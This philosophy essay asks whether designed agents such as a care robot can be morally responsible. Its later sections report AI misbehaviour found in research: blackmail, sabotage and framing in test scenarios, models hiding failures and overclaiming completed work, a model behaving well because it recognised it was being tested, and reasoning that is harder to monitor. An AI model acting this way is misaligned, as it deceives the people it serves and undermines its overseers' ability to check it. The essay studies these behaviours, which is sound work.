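But the nurse is also made of parts. If her cells can together make up an agent with the power to start new chains of events, we would need a further argument to show that circuits never could. Someone who thinks her power comes from an immaterial soul can exclude the robot more easily, by saying that it has no soul. But they then have to explain how a soul moves a brain, and how anyone could tell that a robot lacks one.

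## Thought experiments about agents who were designed

Compatibilists can set aside the disputes about souls and undetermined choices, but many of them still worry about one difference between the care robot and the nurse. Other people decided what the robot would care about so that it would behave in a certain way.

This makes design the hardest case for a compatibilist who wants to allow that machines can be morally responsible. If the robot's design excuses it, the compatibilist has to explain why the nurse's genes and childhood don't excuse her, since she chose neither. If it doesn't, the compatibilist has to accept that someone could plan a murder and build a person who is certain to commit it, and that the person they built would still be responsible. Most of the thought experiments on this problem are about humans.

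### Plum, Beth and Ernie

Pereboom's four cases all concern Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and they differ only in what causes his selfish reasoning. As Michael McKenna explains in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Plum meets several leading compatibilist conditions in every case. He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. He wants to have the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt requires, and responds to reasons in a stable pattern, as Fischer and Ravizza require. He can also generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

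| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | The neuroscientists who created him produce his every state, moment by moment, by something like radio control |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life but cannot control him directly |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, including a normal upbringing |

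Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not to blame in Case 1. He argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. For example, it should not matter whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the murder. He concludes that Plum is not to blame in Case 4 either, and that if determinism is true, nobody is to blame for anything. Caruso (2014), in a summary of Pereboom's later book, says the central claim is that natural causes beyond our control do not differ relevantly from manipulators. The care robot is closest to the Plum of Case 2, because engineers programmed it in advance and nobody controlled it that afternoon.

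Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth compares two agents who end up with the same relevant psychology but acquire it differently. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean fails to persuade her to work harder, so he hires brainwashers to erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth now loves working all day, and whenever she reflects on her values, she endorses them just as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. On his history-sensitive account, responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values.

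In Mele's zygote case, Ernie, unlike Beth, has no earlier values to lose. Diana, a being who knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it becomes will bring about a particular event thirty years later. Ernie grows up to be ideally self-controlled and brings about the event after deliberating rationally. We can compare him with a man who grew from an identical zygote and had the same upbringing and thoughts, but whose zygote nobody had arranged with a result in mind.

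Patrick Todd suggested that Diana's plan might excuse Ernie only for the one event she had in mind. Mele had already offered a version in which Diana plans everything Ernie does. The care robot's makers fall between these two cases, because they set its priorities for every conversation but foresaw hardly any of the conversations.

### A compatibilist argument against robot responsibility

Most arguments against machine responsibility name a capacity, such as consciousness or suffering, and say that machines lack it. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), note that engineers can always promise to build that capacity into the next robot. They therefore grant the robot everything and apply Mele's account to its history:

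1. Suppose a robot has every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them.
2. Engineers gave the robot its basic values.
3. The robot cannot shed those values. Its own psychology prevents it from voluntarily doing anything that would let it get rid of them or greatly weaken them.
4. Values that an agent cannot shed, and did not arrange to have, are compelled.
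5. Compelled values are not authentically the agent's own, so the agent is not responsible for acts rooted in them.
6. The robot is therefore not responsible for acts rooted in its basic values.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a person whose character has external causes can still be autonomous. They deny that the robot is responsible because its character was engineered, not because its behaviour was caused. A compatibilist could therefore accept the argument, blame the nurse and excuse the robot. On this argument, making the robot's choices undetermined would not make it responsible, because its basic values would still have come from engineers.

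Unlike Beth, the robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä address this difference by quoting a passage in which Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. Mele says we can reasonably regard such values as compelled, even though the devil did not bypass any existing ability to control them.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning its own values would not free a robot from its designers' influence, because it has to want something before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by adjusting its behavior to increase a number called a reward. Engineers have to decide what earns the reward before learning starts, and that decision guides what the program learns.

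How much this objective determines depends on what it is. Suppose the company gives two identical learning robots the single goal of earning high comfort ratings from patients. On one ward, patients who hear about small mistakes come to trust the robot and rate it highly, so it becomes honest. On the other, patients rarely discover mistakes, so the second robot learns to hide them. The goal alone doesn't explain why only one robot lies. But both still aim for high ratings, and the honest one would presumably start lying if honesty lowered its ratings enough, so the example supports Hakli and Mäkelä. A broader goal, such as becoming the kind of carer that patients would trust if they knew everything, would support them less, because pursuing it could lead the robot to reject much of what its makers taught it.

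The reward might not be one of the robot's values. Engineers can use it during training and leave it out of the finished program. It would then have shaped what the robot cares about the way getting burned makes a child wary of a hot stove.

Babies also need to want something before they can learn. They are born wanting milk and warmth and disliking pain, and few adults could rid themselves of that dislike. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compulsion does not have to come from an agent, so evolution could compel someone to hold a value just as an engineer could. But then a lie would also be excusable if it came from an inborn dread of disgrace that the nurse could not shed. Hakli and Mäkelä can say that people's values have the right kind of cause, but they never explain what makes a cause the right kind.

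Hakli and Mäkelä come closest with a story about a soldier's son who takes his values from his tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question his aims, gives up nearly all his old commitments and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we could even imagine this happening to a robot. The ability to reject inherited values is a plausible difference between the son and the care robot, whose scoring rule is fixed. However, their first step already grants the robot the ability to reflect on its values and adopt better ones. The third step is therefore false unless the robot can't use that ability to change its basic values. The argument works well against a robot with a fixed scoring rule but doesn't show that every robot must have one.

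### Design as hidden control

Kane distinguishes two ways of controlling people. One is to force or threaten them. The other, which he calls covert nonconstraining control, is to shape their desires so that they do what the controller wants and feel that they have made up their own minds. His example, which McKenna quotes, is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The members of its community can do whatever they like, because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane thinks they lack free will in a deeper sense of the term, since other people created their purposes.

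Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine is like planting an intention in someone's mind, because makers need some assurance that the machine will pursue their goal. If someone plants in a man's mind the intention to hurt a third person, the man is not responsible. If someone instead secretly limits his options to various ways of hurting that person, he may still be responsible for choosing one that he really wants.

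He considers two ways a machine might escape its design. It could use randomness, but following the random result would be part of the design. It could also rewrite its own program, but it would judge each change by standards that came from the original program.

Courtenage thinks that a company that dumps chemical waste in a river can be to blame, even though companies, like robots, are designed for a purpose. He argues that a company's decisions depend on human members whose wills lie outside its design. Directors, for example, can change its policies because of what they care about. A robot may have users and supervisors, but it is not made of them, so he thinks its will remains entirely bound by its design. If he is right, the company that sold the care robot could be to blame for the lie, but the robot could not.

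Unlike Courtenage, Hakli and Mäkelä think it would be unfair to hold a company responsible in its own right, because its members give it its purpose and control everything it does. They admit that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which eventually act without continuous human control. In this respect the care robot looks more independent than the company that made it. Companies are therefore a poor guide to robots, since Courtenage sees a company's human members as a reason to blame it and Hakli and Mäkelä see them as a reason not to.

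Other philosophers have suggested that a person and a machine working together, such as a nurse and a care robot, could form a hybrid agent in which the machine bears part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

Courtenage concedes that a robot's design might influence it so weakly that it could be responsible. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn from others how to do that. He borrows the idea of a threshold from the philosopher Garnett, who argues that other people's influence on us can be weak enough to leave us sufficiently free. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies for machines, but allowing one means that being an artefact isn't enough to excuse a machine.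 We also have to ask how tightly its makers controlled its values. The care robot's makers fixed its scoring rule, so the robot is probably excused.

### The nurse did not choose her upbringing either

Many philosophers deny that being designed excuses anyone from responsibility, and Gudmunsen collects several of their replies. Frankfurt wrote that circumstances beyond our control inevitably shape us, and that what we are matters more than how we became that way. Gary Watson could not see why deliberate shaping should threaten freedom if natural shaping does not. Behdadi and Munthe report a similar argument that a condition excluding machines because they were designed would also exclude people.

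Alejandro Rosas applies this reasoning to goals in *The holy will of ethical machines* (2012). A machine's makers decide the range of things it can pursue, but humans also choose from a range they did not decide. Rosas thinks it matters more that the agent has several possibilities and can defend its own interests. The care robot has several possible replies but no evident interests to defend, so it would meet at most the first of these conditions.

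Fischer thinks the process that leads Plum to kill is not Plum's own in Pereboom's Case 1 but is his own in Case 2, because nobody replaced a process he already had. Fischer therefore accepts that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, and he says the same of Ernie. Mele also expects compatibilists to hold Ernie responsible, since they should see no significant difference between his zygote and an ordinary one. As Gudmunsen notes, Fischer's view does not give Hakli and Mäkelä, who use his account, the support they might expect.

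Mele's judgements about Ernie and the devil's creation are compatible if the important difference is whether the agent can shed its values. The devil's creation is stipulated to be unable to do so, but Ernie's case includes no such stipulation. A compatibilist who follows Mele could then excuse the care robot because its scoring rule is fixed, without having to excuse a robot that could outgrow the values its makers gave it.

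The comparison with upbringing shows that critics of robot responsibility need to say more than that the robot's values came from outside it. It does not follow that every origin is equally good. A child indoctrinated by a cult may deserve more sympathy than one raised by ordinary parents, though neither chose their upbringing.

### Programming that overrides nothing

Benjamin Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, distinguishes between strongly and weakly programmed agents. Bert is *strongly* programmed to be selfish. Whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought that might take hold, the programming makes him reason selfishly instead. Cathy is *weakly* programmed. Early in her life, programmers arranged her brain to resemble the young brain of someone who later became selfish. She then develops her own character, and a kind friend might have changed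 how it developed.

Matheson thinks manipulation removes responsibility only when it overrides some part of the agent's character. If a robber holds a gun to a man's head and makes him take money from a restaurant till, the man is not responsible, because the robber's intentions have overridden his own. Programmers override Bert in a similar way, but they override nothing in Cathy, because she had no character before they programmed her. Matheson concludes that Cathy can be responsible, and so can an android if its makers programmed it weakly and it meets the usual compatibilist conditions.

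He suggests that people who excuse Cathy secretly assume that she has a soul and that the programming overrides it. He then argues, borrowing from the philosopher David Shoemaker, that souls are irrelevant to responsibility even if they exist, because we recognise one another as the same responsible people from day to day without knowing whether anyone has a soul. His explanation of why people excuse Cathy is not very convincing. Someone who doesn't believe in souls could excuse her simply because another person intended her to be selfish.

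The care robot does not clearly belong with either Bert or Cathy. It cannot reason its way out of its programming, because the scoring rule determines every reply, and in this it resembles Bert. But it also resembles Cathy, because it had no earlier character for anyone to override. A robot built with a bias towards calm that it could lose by seeing what happened to deceived patients would be much more like Cathy.

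Other compatibilists challenge Pereboom's argument at Case 1. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution* (2010), argues that constant control bypasses Plum's agency altogether, although Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the background conditions for responsibility in all four cases. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues similarly that a process under direct manipulation does not count as the agent's own intentional action. Such arguments would excuse a care robot whose sentences came from an engineer by remote control, but nobody was operating our robot. Matheson later defended Pereboom's argument against Demetriou in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015), and thought Pereboom had weakened it unnecessarily in response. This defence is compatible with Matheson's earlier objection, which concerns Case 2.

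### Accepting that manipulated agents can be responsible

McKenna calls replies like Demetriou's soft-line, because the compatibilist accepts that the manipulated agent is not responsible and then looks for a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. In most cases he recommends a hard-line reply, in which the compatibilist denies that the manipulated agent clearly lacks responsibility. Soft-line replies can work against particular stories, but an incompatibilist can usually repair the story. For example, if the compatibilist objects that the scientists bypassed Plum's reasoning, the incompatibilist can describe scientists who work *through* his reasoning.

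McKenna then runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary adult who had a normal childhood and can feel remorse, pride, resentment and gratitude. An open-minded reader who doesn't assume that either side is right about determinism should be unsure whether Plum is to blame. Since Pereboom says that nothing relevant changes between neighbouring cases, the reader should also be unsure about Cases 3, 2 and 1. McKenna concludes only that it is not clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility, and he admits that Pereboom's hidden controllers are some reason to think Plum does lack it.

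McKenna's reply is a fair one to an argument that relies on treating similar cases alike. If it works, being designed does not clearly excuse the care robot. But McKenna makes Plum's responsibility plausible by pointing to his rich emotional and moral life, and the robot as described has nothing like it. Even if its software had come about without a designer, an open-minded reader would have little reason to blame the robot. The reply could make a stronger case for holding a machine responsible if the machine had all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant.

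### Can anyone design a moral agent?

Gudmunsen looks for a difference between design and upbringing that would excuse designed agents without excusing everyone. Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally making or changing something so that it has a function. An agent counts as designed only if that function explains much of what it does. The care robot would count as designed, but a person whose genes a scientist had altered to resist cancer would not.

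Gudmunsen starts from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source. An action's source is the cause with the strongest and most reliable link to it across different circumstances. If you decide to go home and go, your decision is normally the source, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, your decision may not be the source.

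But a bad road can be the main cause of a crash without excusing an inattentive driver. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that an agent is not responsible for an action if *another agent's action* is its causal source. Parents and teachers usually don't influence people strongly enough to be the source of most of what they do. Evolution and chance may have a stronger influence, but they are not agents. Most of an ordinary person's actions therefore pass this test, though many of an indoctrinated person's may not.

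Most machines fail because their designers adapt them to get the result they want, which gives the designers a very reliable link to what the machine does. If they wanted a golf ball to behave normally on the Moon, for example, they would make it heavier. A designer who sincerely wanted to create an independent robot would still choose its senses, abilities and limits. Choosing its desires at random from a list might not help either, because the designer would have written the list. Gudmunsen would therefore rather evolve artificial agents.

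For the care robot, the test seems to depend on what the company would have done. If the company wanted robots that hide missed doses, it would have corrected any that turned out honest, so its action is a strong candidate for the source of the lie. If the rule had this effect by accident and nobody was watching for it, the link between the company's action and the lie is weaker. But Gudmunsen also says that a designer's intentions don't matter. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because what designers would correct depends on what they are trying to achieve.

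The test also gives a strange result in another version of Beth's case. Suppose she walks through a natural electrical field that replaces her values with Ann's. Mele thinks this would undermine her autonomy just as the dean's brainwashers did. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth could be responsible in this version, since no other agent was involved. But she loses the same values just as suddenly in both versions, and the loss seems more important than who or what caused it.

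Gudmunsen (2025) is more optimistic about design. *Designing responsible agents* argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories limit their design much more tightly than others.

### Agents with no past

If history matters to moral responsibility, an agent might need to have a certain kind of past, or might only need to avoid certain kinds. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, calls these positive and negative requirements. As he uses the terms, any positive requirement implies that no agent can be responsible for its first action, but a negative requirement does not. Fischer and Ravizza's account of ownership is positive if it requires an agent to learn from its own past actions that it is open to blame.

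Mele is cautious because of a character called Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values already in place. She can shed any of her values, and Mele thinks she could be responsible for what she does in her first moment. He is not sure such a being is possible. On Donald Davidson's view of the mind, she would not yet have any thoughts, because she has had no contact with the things they would be about.

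Mele therefore adds a less magical case. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one the complete psychology of a real person, including false memories. The resulting person, a "minuteling", lives for at most a minute. Mele says he doesn't know whether a minuteling who makes an important moral decision in that minute is responsible for it.

He defends only a negative requirement. On his view, an agent is not responsible for an action if all of these are true:

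1. For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, without the agent's consent, suddenly reversed them and made the action attractive.
4. Because of the new values, the agent could not bring itself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values quite unlike its old ones.

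A newly built care robot does not meet these conditions, because it had no earlier values for anyone to reverse. It is therefore not excused under them, although Mele does not claim that they cover every excuse. A robot that had been honest for years until an overnight software update made it hide mistakes would be much more like Beth. But it would meet the second condition only if it had been responsible for its honesty. If its makers had simply built the honesty in, it would not be excused under these conditions for hiding mistakes.

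Mele's examples of young children suggest a further excuse. In one, Mickey is a kind little boy about to do the first thing for which he could be responsible. Overnight, manipulators replace his values with those of a nasty child, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. McKenna has argued that the source of a small child's first values doesn't matter, because the child never controlled them. Mele thinks it would still be unfair to blame Mickey, because he had already learned a little from the results of his behaviour and would almost certainly not have been unkind without the manipulation. The updated robot could have a similar excuse if it had been learning on the ward and would otherwise have stayed honest.

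Agents without a past are less far-fetched for software than for people. A company could copy everything one robot had learned in a year of work into a new machine before its first shift. If responsibility requires a past of one's own, the original might be to blame for telling a lie, while the copy would not be to blame for telling the same lie for the same reasons on its first day. If responsibility requires only that nobody has manipulated the agent, the copy might be to blame too, unless copying values into a new machine is a kind of manipulation.

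## Assessments of existing AI systems

Mele stipulates Athena's capacities, and Hakli and Mäkelä stipulate those of their imagined robot, but the capacities of real systems have to be checked. Since 2024 a few researchers have applied definitions of freedom to existing AI systems, mainly ones built on large language models. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one word, or part of a word, at a time. Two of the researchers discussed here found a compatibilist kind of free will in such systems, and one found none.

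### Four models and a self-driving car

In an early attempt, *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic one dilemma, in which a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians or go off a cliff with its only passenger. Each model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and then chose. Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, added pedestrians until it changed its answer, and introduced friends who pressured it. Finally, Porter asked it to look for inconsistencies in its earlier answers.

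All four models sacrificed the stranger and saved the mother. They sacrificed her once there were between 3 and 20 pedestrians, depending on the model. Pressure from the friends raised those thresholds to between 5 and 500. All four models found inconsistencies in their own answers, and two proposed changing how they decided. Porter concluded that the models deliberate, respond to reasons and so have a degree of compatibilist free will.

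Porter used a setting that removes randomness from the models' answers, so that chance would not be mistaken for freedom. The results are still weak evidence. Changing one's mind because more people would die makes sense as a response to a reason, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20 pedestrians to 500 because of what some friends said, which looks more like giving in. Two of the models gave ratings outside the scale, one as low as −175. A language model has no mother, so each model was at best answering for a character. Porter had also asked for inconsistencies, so finding some is at least as much evidence that a model can follow instructions as that it cares about being consistent.

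### Voyager and an imaginary drone

In a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's three conditions (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) to two agents. One, Voyager, is a real program that uses a language model to play the video game *Minecraft*. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a survey of AI agents, describes how Voyager builds a library of skills by experimenting in the game. The other, Spitenik, is an imaginary assassin drone. The Debrief's *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?* quotes Martela calling it "fictitious" but elsewhere treats it as a system in use.

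ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* summarises how Martela judged each condition. The agents meet the first because nobody can explain what they do without assuming that they have goals. If Voyager digs for iron, for example, the natural explanation is that it wants to make a better tool. They meet the second because they face several options and choose differently in similar situations. They meet the third because their goals guide their actions in ways that nobody could predict without treating them as agents. Martela grants that they have less freedom than people over their overall purposes, but he thinks the difference is one of degree.

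He calls the result *functional* free will, as distinct from *physical* free will, which would require an escape from determinism and which he thinks humans lack too. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that something has free will if we can't understand its behaviour without assuming it makes free choices. This makes free will depend on what we can explain, whereas List treats a good explanation only as evidence of it.

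Spitenik adds little to the case, since it is an imaginary drone whose author decides how it behaves. Voyager plausibly meets the first condition. Even researchers who can look inside a model describe it as having thoughts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that when Anthropic investigates a model's misbehaviour, the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking". The second condition is harder to judge, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent acts differently in two similar situations, the difference may come from how it weighed its options or only from the random choice of words.

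Martela claims only that each agent meets one of the necessary conditions for moral responsibility. He compares them to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible, and Martela thinks the developer of a drone bears the main responsibility in the same way. Blame of this kind aims to correct the dog and doesn't imply that it deserves anything.

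### Keshet's case against language models

The engineer Joseph Keshet reaches the opposite verdict. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives an argument that covers every system built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
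3. An agent with both has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

Two examples support the first step. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed themselves to a course of action, however bad, and we can ask them to justify it or take it back. A person who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has nothing to justify, because they haven't committed themselves to anything.

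The second step relies on the distinction between original and derived meaning, which the philosopher John Searle made famous. When a person sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard," the thought is about the dog whether or not anyone else interprets it. Its meaning is original, or "intrinsic" in Keshet's terms. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people built it and read it that way, so its meaning is derived. A person who thinks there is a dog when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that reads 22°C in an 18°C room is only faulty. In 1980 Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following rules for matching symbols. People outside would find the answers meaningful, but they would mean nothing to him. He concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding,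 and Keshet thinks language models are in the same position.

Keshet also uses an argument about grounding from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, which holds that a model that has learned only from text knows words only through their relations to other words. This argument applies less clearly to the care robot. If a weight sensor under the tablet cup produced the robot's record of the missed dose, that record depends on a tablet and not only on other words. Keshet answers that models that also process images or sound still rely mostly on text, and cites studies of their errors. But this reflects how engineers have built them so far, and better sensors and training could change it. He could still insist that the record means something only to the nurses. It is then unclear what would count as the record meaning something to the robot, because he explains the idea with human examples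 and offers no test.

On ownership, Keshet goes too far in saying that a model produces each output by a computation that involves no reference to itself. A model's earlier replies are part of the text it works from, and it can criticise and correct them, as Porter's model did. One can fairly ask whether this amounts to taking an action as one's own, and Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the model's view of itself rested on suitable evidence. Keshet treats all such behaviour as simulation.

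Keshet argues that language models fail even the compatibilist's test for free will, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern what they write. His argument doesn't rely on determinism. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, he first defines free will as a capacity to act in ways "not reducible to external causation alone", but he later says that it needs no indeterminism and that his account fits compatibilism. However, a system governed by statistical correlations could also respond to reasons, just as the nurse responds to reasons although her neurons follow the laws of chemistry. To show that a model doesn't, Keshet would have to show that its statistical patterns don't follow the reasons in a situation, which is partly a matter for experiment.

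### Drawing a word at random

At each step a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose the patient asks whether she has had her tablet, and the care robot's model gives "Yes", which is a lie, a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. Engineers can have the robot always pick the likelier word, in which case it always lies. Or they can have it draw at random, using a setting called temperature to make the probabilities more or less even. For a temperature *T*, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

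- At *T* = 1 the robot lies 60% of the time.
- At *T* = 0.5 it lies about 69% of the time, since 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69.
- At *T* = 2 it lies about 55% of the time.

Another option is to draw only from the smallest group of words whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only "Yes" remains, so the robot once again always lies.

Keshet's title refers to this step. Random sampling makes different replies possible, but the robot does not endorse the word that comes out. This is right, and it is a simple form of the luck objection. The rate of lying depends on a number someone at the company set. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, a 2024 paper on how machines break ties, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to reach a similar conclusion. Chang thinks that a person facing evenly matched options can *will* one consideration to be their reason. The paper finds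 that neither randomness nor the other methods AI systems mostly use can do this.

A compatibilist can agree that randomness is not a source of freedom. Porter removed the randomness and still claimed to find free will. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, a 2026 paper on freedom in biological and artificial systems, also rejects noise as a source of freedom. It looks for freedom in how an agent generates and evaluates alternatives, which could all be deterministic. For the care robot, this would mean examining whatever process assigned 0.6 to "Yes".

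Those probabilities come from training, which Keshet describes partly incorrectly. He writes that sampling plays no part in training and that models learn without generating anything on their own. This is true of pretraining, the first and longest stage, but not of reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use afterwards. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word of a text someone else wrote, always given the correct earlier words. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, usually by sampling, and training makes the replies that a grader rewards highly more likely.

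Suppose the care robot's model answers the patient's question ten times in training, with six lies and four honest replies. Training will make the honest replies more likely if the grader gives points for accuracy, but it will make the lies more likely if the grader gives points for keeping patients calm. The random draws therefore affect what the model tends to do later, as well as adding variety to its replies. A model trained this way has also learned from the results of its own replies, which Keshet's description leaves out. Correcting his description doesn't refute his conclusion, because the developers chose the grader and a model could learn to score well without any of its states having original meaning.

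### How developers train values into a model

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic trains values into its model Claude. After pretraining, the company trains the model on more pretraining-style text, including documents about Claude's "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AI systems that behave well. It also trains the model on example conversations that show good answers to difficult questions. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning on many different simulated tasks.

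Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could get closer to its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so at an average rate of 22%. To find out which training would stop this behaviour, they trained the model further in different ways and measured the rate again.

| Further training | Rate of bad behaviour |
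|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI more often explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations giving advice to users with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same correct behaviour, so the large difference between them seems to come from the explanations. The result in the last row is more surprising, because in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail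 rate from 65% to 19%.

This looks a little like Delarivière's responsibility strategy, because something in the explanations carried over to situations the training didn't cover. But nobody persuaded Claude, since training adjusted its internal numbers to fit millions of words of text and Claude had no opportunity to disagree. Gudmunsen would probably still call the result moral deference, although a model that has learned the reason for a rule has more to reason from than one that has learned only the rule.

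### Do models act on moral reasons consistently?

Keshet objects that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a defense of breaking them in another, without detecting the conflict. People also contradict themselves in this way, so it is more useful to ask how often models do it and what triggers it.

He cites a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who gave the same moral dilemmas to language models and to people. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A care robot with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I tell her about the missed dose?" and to "Should I keep the missed dose from her?" The wording of a question is not a reason for or against honesty, so these answers don't show the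 intelligible pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. The biases probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so they may be weaker or absent in newer models.

Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that, in one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They attribute this to the model treating such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters act. If so, its good behaviour depended partly on the role it was given. We would not consider a nurse honest if she told the truth under her own name but lied whenever her badge showed a different one.

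The training that only showed Claude declining to misbehave improved its scores on tests that resembled the examples, but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The training on advice did better in an audit. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company that trained its robot to be honest about heart tablets would therefore be unwise to assume that it would also be honest about falls.

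Less formal reports also describe models that hide their own failures, as the care robot did. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that play down problems in their work and write reports that convince a reviewer they have finished when they haven't. Sometimes this worked even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. The post gives no rates, and it tentatively explains the behavior as a learned tendency to play down problems.

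Experiments like these can show which considerations change what a model does, how regularly they do so and whether the pattern makes sense. Fischer and Ravizza's second and third requirements are mostly about these things. The experiments cannot reveal categorical freedom. The 22% rate is an average over different stories and random draws, so it does not show that Claude could have gone either way in a given case. If the engineers fixed the story and the draws, Claude would in principle do the same thing every time.

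### The reasons a model gives and the reasons it acts on

The care robot's few honest replies would mean little if a nurse had been listening each time, and something similar has happened with a real model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it was responding to the moral reasons or to being checked.

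Asking the model does not settle the matter, since its answer is more behaviour of the same kind. Kutasov and colleagues write that training on "reasoning" works better, but they mean the explanation that the model gives to the user. They had switched off the longer private reasoning that Claude can write before it answers. A robot could learn to cite the risk to a patient's heart whenever it is honest, even if something else causes its honesty.

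Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic now puts more work into examining models' internal states directly.

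Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to describe a model's internal state in ordinary words. The state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to turn that list into a description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both copies score higher the closer the rebuilt list is to the original, so the description has to carry information about the state. The researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which, as they put it, Claude believed that someone was testing it but did not say so.

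With a tool like this, engineers might be able to read the care robot's state when it settled on "Yes" and see whether it was representing the patient's distress or the chance that a nurse would find out. They would need to check the descriptions, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the numbers and not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods for this reason. Even a true description would show only what the robot was representing. To learn whether the chance of discovery was its reason for lying, the engineers would have to change that part of its state and see whether it then told the patient the truth.

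## Surveys and experiments on how people judge machines

The patient's family, the nurses and perhaps a jury would have to judge the care robot without access to its internal states. Psychologists and experimental philosophers study such judgements by giving people short stories about robots or AI systems and asking who is free, responsible or to blame.

### Robots that feel and robots that only seem to

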